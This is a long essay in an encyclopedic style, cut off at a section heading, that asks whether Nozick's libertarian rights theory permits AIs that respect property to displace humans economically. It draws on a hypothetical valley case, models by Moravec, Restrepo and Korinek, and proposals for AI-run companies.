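# Displacement of humans by AIs that respect property rights

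## Side-constraints, property and a test case

The displacement of humans by AIs that respect property rights is a hypothetical future in which AI systems outcompete people for work, land and energy while obeying every rule of a free market. The AIs don't kill, steal, lie or break contracts. But they work for less than a person needs to live on, and they can pay more for land and electricity than most people can. Wages fall, the cost of living rises, and eventually a great many humans can't afford to live, even though the AIs have used no force against them. It seems obvious by then that something has gone wrong, but much less obvious what, because each step was an offer, a sale or a refusal to sell, which people ordinarily have every right to make.

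Libertarians have the most trouble here, since they hold that force and fraud are roughly the only things people may not do to each other. The best-known philosophical statement of that view is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), which argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract and otherwise leaves people alone. His theory is a good test because it permits so much. If it forbids the displacement, most rival theories will too, but if it permits it, that is a problem for anyone who counts on property rights to keep humans safe.

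### Rights as limits on action

Nozick begins by saying that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". He understood these rights as side-constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do to others whatever its goals. An alternative is to aim to minimise rights violations. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* shows the difference. W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. If the aim is to minimise murders, A should kill B. Under a side-constraint, A may not kill B, and A wrongs no one by refraining, even though W then murders three people.

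An AI in A's place with the goal of minimising theft might rob one household to stop a gang from robbing three. If it instead had a side-constraint against theft, it would rob nobody, but it would have no duty to do anything about the gang. It also wouldn't have to care about people. It could pursue any goal, such as covering the land with solar farms, as long as it didn't use force or fraud.

Nozick's argument for side-constraints starts from the fact that a person can sensibly accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, extend this reasoning to society and let some people be harmed if others gain more. Nozick replied that there are only separate people, with no larger social person who gets the benefit back, so sacrificing one of them for the rest "uses him and benefits the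 others". John Rawls, the liberal philosopher whose theory of justice Nozick attacks later in the book, had made nearly the same objection to utilitarianism. Rawls went on to look for principles that everyone would agree to under suitable conditions, while Nozick moved directly to a ban on sacrificing anybody.

This argument has gaps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian need not believe in any giant social person. She can hold that it is rational to minimise losses, whoever bears them, and that a single life is just the case where one person bears them all. Even if gains to one person can't outweigh losses to another, it doesn't follow that whoever imposes the loss wrongs the loser. Nozick offered suggestive material for that further claim, but not a compelling case.

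Nozick also wavered over how strict the constraints are. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which others need the owner's consent, from a liability rule, under which they may go ahead without it if they pay full compensation. In his chapter on risk, Nozick treats rights as protected by a liability rule, at least where full compensation is feasible, but by the chapter on distributive justice he again requires consent. A liability rule would let a state tax people without their consent as long as each of them got protection worth the money, but Nozick did not adopt this position. In a footnote, he left open whether the constraints might be overridden to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

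### What people owe each other

Nozick thinks all natural rights are negative, meaning that they oblige others to refrain from something, such as hitting the holder or taking her bicycle. A positive right obliges somebody to provide something, and for Nozick it has to come out of some special dealing between the two parties, usually a contract. On his view, even the natural right not to be murdered doesn't include a right to protection from murderers, which is a service people have to buy.

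Food looks like the same kind of thing. Nozick wrote in another footnote that a right to life does not include a right to everything a person needs to live. So on the face of it, a scrupulous AI firm with a full granary must not interfere with its hungry neighbours, but it owes them grain only if it promised them some.

Popular accounts of libertarianism often start instead from self-ownership, the idea that each person owns their body and labour much as they might own a horse. Many readers think Nozick's theory rests on this idea, an impression that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* trace mainly to a 1995 book by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. But Nozick hardly uses the idea in his case for side-constraints. He brings it in when he discusses redistribution, writing that to seize the results of someone's labour is to seize hours of his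 life, and that it makes the takers "a part-owner of you", in a passage reproduced on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian.

Self-ownership does little to protect workers who compete with AIs. It forbids anyone to force them to work or to take their pay, but it doesn't guarantee them any particular wage, or that anyone will hire them at all.

A ban on aggression is incomplete without a prior theory of property. Aggression means force, theft, fraud or the threat of force against a person or their property, so nobody can identify the aggressor without already knowing who owns what. Suppose a hungry man climbs a fence and starts eating apples, and a guard drags him out. The man is the aggressor if the orchard belongs to the guard's employer, but otherwise the guard is.

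### The entitlement theory

Nozick's entitlement theory of property has three principles, which cover acquiring unowned things, transferring owned things, and rectifying past injustice. A holding is just if it came from a just acquisition, from just transfers that go back to one, or from the correction of an earlier wrong. Because only this history matters, the owner need not deserve the holding or have any use for it.

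The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why Nozick thought history so important. Three people could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13, or of 20, 8 and 8. A utilitarian who goes by total income picks the second set, which adds up to 39. An egalitarian picks the first. The example then adds that in the second set the person on 4 is the slave of the person on 22, with the third as overseer, that in the first set the slave is partly free, and that in the last he is entirely free. Nobody could infer this from the incomes. By the same reasoning, Nozick could not judge whether anything unjust had happened from a table showing that humans own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest.

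Nozick never spelled out the three principles, each of which he called a "complicated truth", and critics have filled in the details unfavourably. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill out of one kitchen and into another, whose owner innocently takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet surely the pin still belongs to the first cook. A just transfer must therefore require more than the absence of wrongdoing, presumably some informed and voluntary dealing between the two sides. A farmer's sale to an AI that knows vastly more than the farmer may not clearly count as informed. Appropriation, which means making an unowned thing one's property, must also meet a condition called the Lockean proviso, that it leave others well enough placed. Nozick believed that a free market would not in practice violate this proviso.

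His most famous argument for the theory starts from whatever distribution of money seems fairest. A million fans then pay Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents each to watch him play basketball, and he ends up with $250,000. If the starting distribution was just and so was every payment, how could the result be unjust? If the fans were entitled to their money, surely they were entitled to give it to him. People who stayed at home had no claim on the fans' money before the game, so it is hard to see how they could have a claim on Chamberlain's afterwards.

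The argument works the same way if an AI firm takes Chamberlain's place. Millions of people buy cheap legal advice or freight from it, a little at a time, until it is very rich. Unlike Chamberlain's fortune, though, the fortunes of AI firms might make bread more expensive for people who bought nothing from them, if the firms spend the money on land and energy.

### Who owns the machines

The scenario has two versions. In the first, AIs own property and earn, save and buy for themselves, and the human wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that humans own, can fall towards zero. In the second, a few humans own the AIs, and the human wealth share can stay at 100 per cent while most humans own almost nothing.

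A tenant who can no longer pay the rent may not notice whether the property belongs to an AI or a human billionaire, but the difference could be large for Nozick's theory. He linked side-constraints to traits such as sentience, rationality, free will and the ability to guide one's life by an overall plan. An AI that lacked these traits might have to respect human property without having any claim that humans respect its own. If so, a government could take its land without wronging anyone. This argument doesn't apply to a human billionaire's land, so the version with human owners is probably harder to object to in Nozick's terms, even though it sounds less alarming.

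It is also much nearer to present law. According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, since April 2026, deciding on stock and prices and hiring the staff. Luna cannot own the shop. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to prevent such recognition. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AIs from owning property. No other country seems to let an AI own property in its own name either.

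However, an owner does not have to be a person in the everyday sense, since corporations can own property. Lawyers call human beings natural persons and corporations juristic persons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 is traditionally credited with the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, under which a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul. An AI that controls a company therefore also controls any land the company owns.

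Some legal scholars think that software can already own property. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that the statutes on limited liability companies, a common American business form, can give software the basic capabilities of a legal person, including ownership. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) argues similarly that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company, and treats this as a serious danger. Courts may not allow this, and Bayern's essay is a reply to critics who expect judges to find a way to stop it.

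Two governments want the law to provide explicitly for management by AI. Under a June 2026 draft bill from the State of Delaware (2026), an "artificial intelligence company" would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member, which must be a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity, not another such company. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, the company would hold and dispose of property at the agent's direction. (Nay runs the company that leads the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) The programme would be a supervised trial that lapses after 30 months. Quinn notes that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November.

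Argentina's government sent its own bill, for "Automated Companies", to Congress on 29 May. Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. It had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' attacks on it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for a company "owned by humans, run by AIs", with public registers so that courts can find its assets. Some scholars would go further and let advanced AIs own property outright, though this is still only a proposal. Hoel and Aguirre regard machine-only corporations as a slippery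 slope towards human disempowerment.

### The valley case

A hypothetical case shows what each theory implies. A valley has 1,000 inhabitants. Three hundred of them own all the land, justly by Nozick's three principles, and the other 700 rent from them or work for wages. A hundred independent AI firms arrive and offer market prices for land. Of the owners, 250 sell and 50 refuse, and the firms accept the refusals. They threaten and deceive nobody, and they honour every lease until it runs out. Wages then fall and food prices rise until many residents can no longer earn the cost of subsistence, which is the price of the food, shelter, energy and care a person needs to stay alive.

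The case works whether the firms own themselves or belong to a handful of distant shareholders. The number of firms matters more. If the farms were of similar size, each firm now has two or three. No firm has cornered the land or could have moved prices much by its own purchases.

The 700 people who never had land are the *non-owners*. They made no sale or agreement and received nothing. They are like the man who stayed at home while Chamberlain played, except that their bread now costs more.

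The 250 *sellers* agreed to what happened to their land and got a price that was fair at the time. They are left with money, and how long it lasts depends on future food prices.

The 50 *holdouts* still have their fields, and nobody has touched their fences. They can eat what they grow. Higher food prices even help a farmer who has some to sell, as long as the crop pays for everything else the household has to buy.

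## How lawful competition could price humans out of what they need

The valley case assumes that wages fall and food prices rise. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a reason to expect both in his 1999 book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. A year later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage with alarm in his *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

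Moravec argued from a biological precedent. South America's marsupials were separated from their northern competitors until the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. Placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems then came south and eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach, until "biological humans would be squeezed out of existence". Humans would lose out as a side effect of this competition, without robots attacking them. But Moravec didn't expect a completely free market, and thought governments could support people for a long while by taxing what the robots produce.

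His argument is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. AIs come to do all work more cheaply than humans.
2. The number of AIs keeps growing for as long as adding another one pays.
3. The necessities of human life need fixed inputs, meaning resources such as land whose supply does not grow when the price rises, and AIs can use these too.
4. Human income falls below the cost of subsistence.

If all of this happens, people can't buy what they need to live. Economists argue mostly about the fall in income, which is supposed to follow from the rest.

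### How cheap machine work could get

The cost of work done on a computer is falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill.

Physical work is harder to automate, as Moravec himself had pointed out in 1988. Walking and picking things up feel effortless to people but take far more computation than mathematics, which feels hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) works out what this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, could mean for wages. In its numerical example, half the economy's work is cognitive and half is physical, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If the world's computing power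 grows by 22 per cent a year, AIs can take over the cognitive half after 11.5 years, but the physical half only after about 92. Workers still receive about half of all income during the eighty years in between, and they keep receiving it permanently if some essential physical task can never be automated.

The 92-year figure depends heavily on the growth rate. At 13-fold a year, a ten-million-fold gap closes in a little over six years, although Epoch AI measured that rate for maths, science and games, not robots. It is harder to believe that machines will never be able to do some physical tasks. Human bodies do this work on three meals a day, so the laws of physics evidently allow it. Physical work probably gives people more time, perhaps a lot more, but that doesn't refute Moravec.

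### Comparative advantage and the wage cap

Even if AIs can do all work more cheaply than humans, they won't necessarily do all of it. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo, two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in one hour a robot does as much bookkeeping as 20 people, but only as much fruit picking as four. Each hour a person spends picking fruit frees the robot for 15 minutes, enough time to do five hours' worth of human bookkeeping. The robot's owner therefore profits from hiring the person if the wage is low enough.

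If a robot-hour costs $2 and replaces four human hours of picking, nobody will pay a human picker more than $0.50 an hour. At that wage the picker earns $5 in a ten-hour day, which we can assume is exactly the cost of subsistence. If the robot's hourly cost then halves, the most the picker can earn is $0.25 an hour, or $2.50 a day. Both sides still prefer that deal to no deal, but the picker can't live on it.

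Even optimists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, accept this point. When a reader of the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, the essay's author agreed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise says that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

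The economist Noah Smith applies the principle more carefully in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that humans could keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power or a restriction on the land and energy that data centres may use. In the fruit-picking example, a shortage that pushed the price of a robot-hour to $200 would raise the cap on wages to $50. But firms respond to a chip shortage by building more chip factories. A legal limit on land could last much longer, though the market would then not be the completely free one Moravec had in mind.

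Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, which seems to support the optimists. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, answers that earlier machines typically took over particular tasks, so people could move to others. If a technology can substitute for people in every task, including tasks nobody has invented yet, the cap on wages applies to any work they move to.

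### Restrepo's case for higher wages

However, cheap robots should also make bread cheaper. The fall from $5 to $2.50 doesn't harm the fruit picker if the price of everything she buys has halved too. In the best-known model of this kind, average wages end up higher than they were before AGI.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, because its price would explode if the economy kept growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality and the arts, is supplementary. In his model, AIs eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work to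 humans.

Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is all human work measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. The wage for a given skill is *A* multiplied by the compute needed to replicate the hardest task that a person with this skill can do. The fruit picker's $0.50 is a simple case of this. She picks fruit because that is where she saves the robot the most time, and her wage is the value of the time saved.

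Labour's share of all income goes to zero in this model. By the estimates Restrepo cites, all human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations a second, while computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. The wage does not go to zero. If every kind of work comes to need half as much compute, *A*, the output from each unit of compute, doubles and the wage stays the same.

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to prove that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers left to set up a "no-AGI zone", they would produce things the old way and earn the old wages. But a competitive economy arranges production so that no rearrangement could increase output. The group therefore can't produce more in the zone than it did outside, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

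This is a formal version of a common reply to Moravec, which is that if AIs offer people a bad deal, people can ignore the AIs and go on trading with each other as before, with the farmer still feeding the carpenter and the carpenter still mending the farmer's roof.

Restrepo's result is about workers as a group, so some workers can still lose. When new software automates the last task in which a skill was scarce, wages for that skill drop suddenly. In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers start from an economy that already has a good deal of it. They also cite research finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

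The greater problem is that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues likewise argue that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour.

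Restrepo thinks the damage would still be limited. AGI should help expand the supply of land and energy, and if it doesn't, the income from them will rise, which is good for humans because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, at least at the start, but in the valley only 300 people do, and the other 700 own only their labour.

### Who can afford a hectare

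In a free market, a field goes to whoever will pay most for it. Suppose an AI firm can earn $50,000 a year from a hectare by covering it with solar panels. A farmer who wants to rent the same hectare has to match that. If it takes 0.2 hectares to feed one person, the land for one person's food rents for $10,000 a year, before the cost of seed and transport. A fruit picker on $5 a day earns $1,825 a year. Halving the cost of robots makes it cheaper to harvest her food, but it doesn't lower the rent, and may well raise it by making the solar panels more profitable.

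Landowners gain from the same price rise. A holdout with one hectare can grow food for herself on a fifth of it and rent out the rest for $40,000 a year. (Whether the people who lose from such a price effect, a loss caused only by others' buying and selling, have a moral complaint is a further question.)

The closed human economy now looks much less secure. Suppose the valley has 300 hectares, one per farm, and can feed 1,500 people. Once 250 owners have sold, the 50 holdouts have 50 hectares, enough to feed themselves and 200 neighbours, with whom they can trade as before. The remaining 750 residents can't eat from that land, even if they are willing to work for it. Some of them are sellers, who can buy food from elsewhere until their money runs out, but most never owned anything. Even the 200 neighbours depend on the holdouts' loyalty, since a holdout gives up $10,000 a year in rent for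 each neighbour she feeds. People can go on trading among themselves as before only if they keep enough land and keep it off the market.

Better technology might still keep food affordable for the valley's residents. If AIs invented a way to feed a person from 0.02 hectares, that land would rent for $1,000 a year, which even the fruit picker could afford if her other costs were low. AI firms might also prefer deserts, where their solar panels would displace no crops. The outcome depends on whether the land needed per person falls faster than the price of land rises, and that depends on how many AIs are bidding.

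### Korinek's race for resources

An AI firm can copy software almost instantly, so hardware is the main limit on its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models.

Supporters of property rights for AIs reply that scarcity slows this growth, which seems right. Under secure property rights, whoever adds an AI has to pay for the land and power it uses, and as these get more expensive, adding more stops making sense. But the growth stops only when the last AI added barely covers its own costs. If AIs can earn more from a hectare than people can, the price of land will pass what people can afford before it gets high enough to stop the growth.

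The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, built a model of this race. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that human numbers tend to grow until they press against the food supply. Korinek applies the idea to humans and machines alike. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves, both supply labour, and both multiply when they get more than they need for upkeep. In the simplest version, they share one fixed input, *T*, which could be land or energy, and total output is

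*Y* = *T*ᵅ(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities, and α is the fixed input's share of output. A machine that is four times as productive as a person can replace four people. Because *T* never grows, each extra worker of either kind adds less output than the one before.

Machines therefore multiply until one more of them would earn no more than its upkeep. A human does *A*ₕ/*A*ₘ as much work as a machine, so the human wage is then at most the machine's upkeep multiplied by *A*ₕ/*A*ₘ. If a machine costs $2 an hour to keep running and does the work of four people, the human wage is $0.50 an hour, as in the fruit-picking example. But this time cheap bread can't make up for the low wage, because the model measures wages in the good that people live on. Every improvement in machine productivity lowers the human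 wage in real terms.

With many goods and a more general kind of production, Korinek finds that human wages and human numbers both go to zero as machines improve, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- AIs have no property rights, so humans own everything else.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed inputs that go into human necessities.
- Human labour is essential to something that AIs can't do without.

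When humans own everything, machines earn just their upkeep, and humans collect all the income from land. Korinek calls such machines "emancipated but broke". If they are productive enough, the valley can support more humans with them than without them. The same machines can therefore enrich humanity or eliminate it, depending on who owns the land. But Korinek treats humans as a single group with a single budget. If a few people hold all the land, humans as a group still own it, but everyone else has only a falling wage to live on.

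The desert solar farms nearly meet the condition about fixed inputs, but modern farming uses energy as well as soil, and AIs need energy too. Moravec's first premise already rules out essential human labour.

AIs would not need to start out rich. Korinek notes in his 2018 presentation *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that AIs could accumulate resources under ordinary property rights because they are more productive or more patient than humans. An AI that reinvests nearly everything it earns will eventually own more than a family that has to spend part of its income on food. He says the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce.

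### Why the machines don't need customers

Many people doubt that lawful competition could price humans out of what they need, because they think firms need human customers. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where ten owners of nets and ladders employ 100 workers to catch fish and harvest coconuts. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. The worry is that the owners would lose their customers if machines replaced the workers. If this worry were sound, AI firms would have a selfish reason to keep people solvent.

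Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. An AI firm that buys electricity from another AI firm is a customer, and the second firm can spend the money on chips from a third. In his model, an economy in which machines produce solely for machines works. The industry that makes consumer goods for humans would shrink, but its land and power would go to suppliers of whatever AIs buy.

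A market can price humans out without anyone choosing that outcome. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few mutant machines copy themselves more than one-for-one. If buyers can't reliably tell the mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that prices alone won't necessarily steer production back towards human needs.

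### When fixed inputs start to matter

A later model, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), gives some idea of the timing. It assumes that machines take over tasks in order of how much computation they require, starting with the least demanding. Automation pushes wages down by making labour less scarce, while the accumulation of capital pushes them up by making labour scarcer relative to machines. Capital accumulation can outweigh automation and keep wages rising forever if enough very hard tasks always remain, but wages collapse if machines master every task. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages collapse before it is complete. In one where it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

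Korinek and Suh then add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. Machines need minerals too, so adding more machines eventually becomes unprofitable, and capital accumulation can no longer keep up with automation. Wages eventually fall even if machines can never do some tasks. In a simulation where 10 per cent of income goes to paying for minerals and automation proceeds at a steady, unremarkable pace, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker's wage is no higher than the return on the machine that could replace her.

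A collapse in this sense needn't mean starvation, because the model has no cost of subsistence and its single representative household owns all the capital and supplies the labour. Korinek and Suh also show that automated research could raise every kind of income, including wages, at an accelerating rate. They expect fixed inputs to eventually limit both production and research, but they don't model the two effects together. So their simulations support Moravec's view of the long-run direction of wages, but don't show whether wages would ever fall below what a person needs.

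### Would people still pay for people?

Some goods are valuable because a human made them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson bases his optimism on this in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery in January 2026. He was responding to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which predicted that nearly everything would end up belonging to the richest investors. Thompson argues that people will still want human podcasters, artists and lovers, and will pay for them because they are human. He also notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1 per cent two centuries later, with new and better-paid work replacing the old.

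Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) makes a stronger case for the objection than Thompson did. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, and that each additional good of either kind adds less than the one before. She can live very well without any human labour. But once she has plenty of robot-made goods, another robot-made chair is worth almost nothing to her, while a concert is still worth something. She ends up spending nearly all her money on human performers, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

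But he doubts this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, including natural resources, beaches and historical artefacts. Lawsuits and arms races can absorb almost any amount of machine labour, since each side wants more than its opponent has. Concerts also take up time that people might rather spend on far more absorbing machine-made entertainment. Mining alone currently makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent.

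Some experimental evidence suggests that human involvement adds value. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, while the same exclusivity raised bids for an AI-generated print by 21 per cent. He expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses and craftspeople. He concedes that labour's total share of income may still shrink, and that his argument works best for rich countries.

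Moravec's argument depends more on who the customers are than on how strong their tastes are. If a small number of humans own the AIs, they may well hire many singers and nurses, and a patron with a fortune in AI shares could easily afford the $10,000 it costs to rent land for a singer's food. The valley's 700 non-owners would then live by serving distant shareholders, provided there were enough shareholders to employ them all. But if AIs own most of the wealth themselves, a human singer's audience would consist mainly of other humans who are getting poorer, since nothing suggests that a solar farm's AI manager would pay extra for a human voice.

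Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met. It might not matter for furniture or medical advice, which robots can produce more of, but they can't produce more land. Someone who has been outbid for the land that grows her food doesn't have every material desire met.

### The horse comparison

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, because engines had replaced them on farms and roads. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, since a horse could have pulled a plough while a tractor did something more valuable. But a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed, so owners bred fewer horses, and many of those that remain are kept for entertainment.

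*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to think that humans will fare better than horses did. AIs are not the near-perfect substitutes for humans that engines were for horses. Humans can use new technology and capital to become more productive. Humans also own the AIs, so they will spend part of the proceeds on things that other humans make. A follow-up, *What about the horses*, adds that wages have risen even while the supply of human labour grew enormously, because capital and technology grew faster. It argues that accumulating capital could raise human wages even if humans had to compete with a perfect substitute.

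The difference in substitutability is only temporary if AIs come to do all work more cheaply. The point about capital holds as long as capital can keep accumulating, which Korinek and Suh's fixed input eventually prevents. Ownership is a more durable difference between humans and horses, because horses owned nothing. If they had owned the pastures, farmers with tractors would have had to rent the land from them, and the horses would have grown rich from the invention that replaced their labor. The valley's 50 holdouts are in a similar position. Its 700 non-owners are much more like the actual horses, except that they may have savings, votes or relatives who would support them.

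People who own shares might do better still. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may fall below subsistence, but they expect most people to become vastly better off, partly because people also have investment income.

### Early signs in wages and electricity bills

A fall in labour's share of national income, the most obvious measure to watch, is weak evidence that people are getting poorer. Trammell points out that Italians earn a small share of the world's income but are still better off than they would be if they were the only people in the world. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (June 2026) models this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers can swap workers for AI. In the model, more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above 1/α, where α is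 ordinary physical capital's share of income. If α is a third, then at any elasticity between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages while cutting labour's share.

Forecasts for the next few years don't show a general collapse of wages either. In the most extreme 2030 scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 per cent higher. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. This is an AI company's projection, and it ends long before the supply of land would become the main constraint.

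In 2018 Korinek saw possible early signs of the race for resources in the declining labour share, rising wages for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. He claimed only that these trends were consistent with his model, and they fit an ordinary technology boom just as well, since people with scarce skills then earn more and bid up the price of houses near their offices.

Household electricity prices are a more direct test of Moravec's mechanism, because data centres and homes draw power from the same grids. But household bills also depend on the cost of fuel, power line upkeep and storm repairs, so a rise in a region with many data centres may have other causes. A large new customer can even lower everyone else's bills by paying part of the grid's fixed costs. Power companies also do build new plants, but this takes years, so even a rise caused by data centres might only show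 that demand had grown faster than construction.

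## Whether outbidding, buying out or crowding people violates their rights

Suppose Moravec was right about the economics, and most of the valley's people can no longer afford to live. The AI firms have outbid them for food, undercut their wages and bought most of the farms. The firms' machines hum, give off heat and shade the remaining fields. If the firms have violated people's rights, at least one of these acts must count as aggression.

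### Outbidding people for bread and work

Libertarians generally deny that a price effect can be aggression. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Rothbard, 1982), Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, gives the example of a man who sells razor blades profitably until a rival brings out a better one with a Teflon coating. The man's stock then loses much of its value. Rothbard argues that the man has a right not to have his blades taken or broken, but no right to have people buy them. The blades' value was only what other people were willing to pay, so a right to that value would be a right to their money.

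Likewise, a cheaper robot can take away a fruit picker's customers without violating her rights, because she doesn't own her customers. Nozick agrees that an act can make people worse off without being a candidate for prohibition. It must first cross the boundary of their rights, and declining to buy from someone doesn't.

If the strawberry picker had a right to $5 a day, the robot's owner would violate it, but so would a neighbour who offered to pick for $4, an orchard owner who retired, and shoppers who stopped buying strawberries. A right to affordable bread would restrict bakers and everyone who bids against the hungry for flour. Such rights would also conflict. A rise in the price of grain hurts the valley's non-owners and helps a holdout with grain to sell, and a fall does the reverse, so any change in the price would wrong somebody. Unlike a rule against hitting people, a rule against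 affecting prices would be impossible to obey, because even a person who stops buying bread lowers its price a little.

That seems decisive against a right to any particular price, but less convincing against the narrower complaint that nobody should be priced out of what they need to live. The razor-blade man can presumably find other work, while the valley's workers can't find any that pays enough to feed them. But the workers are then claiming a right to enough to live on, whatever it costs, which is a positive right of the kind Nozick rejects.

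In online debates about AI risk, some people call this kind of displacement a "rising tide". One argument is that libertarians have to say humans lost a fair competition. They would even have to side with the AIs if the humans banded together and demanded payment from them, because on libertarian principles the humans would be extortionists.

This describes the theory correctly as far as price effects go. (Nozick's proviso on appropriation might still restrict the AIs, although he expressly set aside losses from competition.) The usual reply is that secure property would solve the problem. Every living human would get a random share of the whole universe now and could trade it, and human titles would be enforced against AIs as strictly as against anyone else. Humans could then live on rent when their labour was worthless. In the valley, the 700 non-owners would become landlords somewhere,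 and the firms' demand for land would make them richer.

This would probably work as long as people kept their shares, but it works by changing who owns what at the start. It doesn't show that anyone's rights are violated in the valley as it stands, where the 700 own nothing. They also couldn't easily demand a share on Nozick's principles, since nobody acquires a galaxy just by being alive when someone draws up the list. And people might not keep their shares for long, because AIs could offer cash today for a star that nobody will reach for thousands of years, and plenty of people would take it. Defenders of the scheme answer that anyone who cares about the distant future can buy from those who don't, and that if AIs care about it most, they may as well end up with it, but this is a good answer only if the sales are fair.

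### When a sale is voluntary

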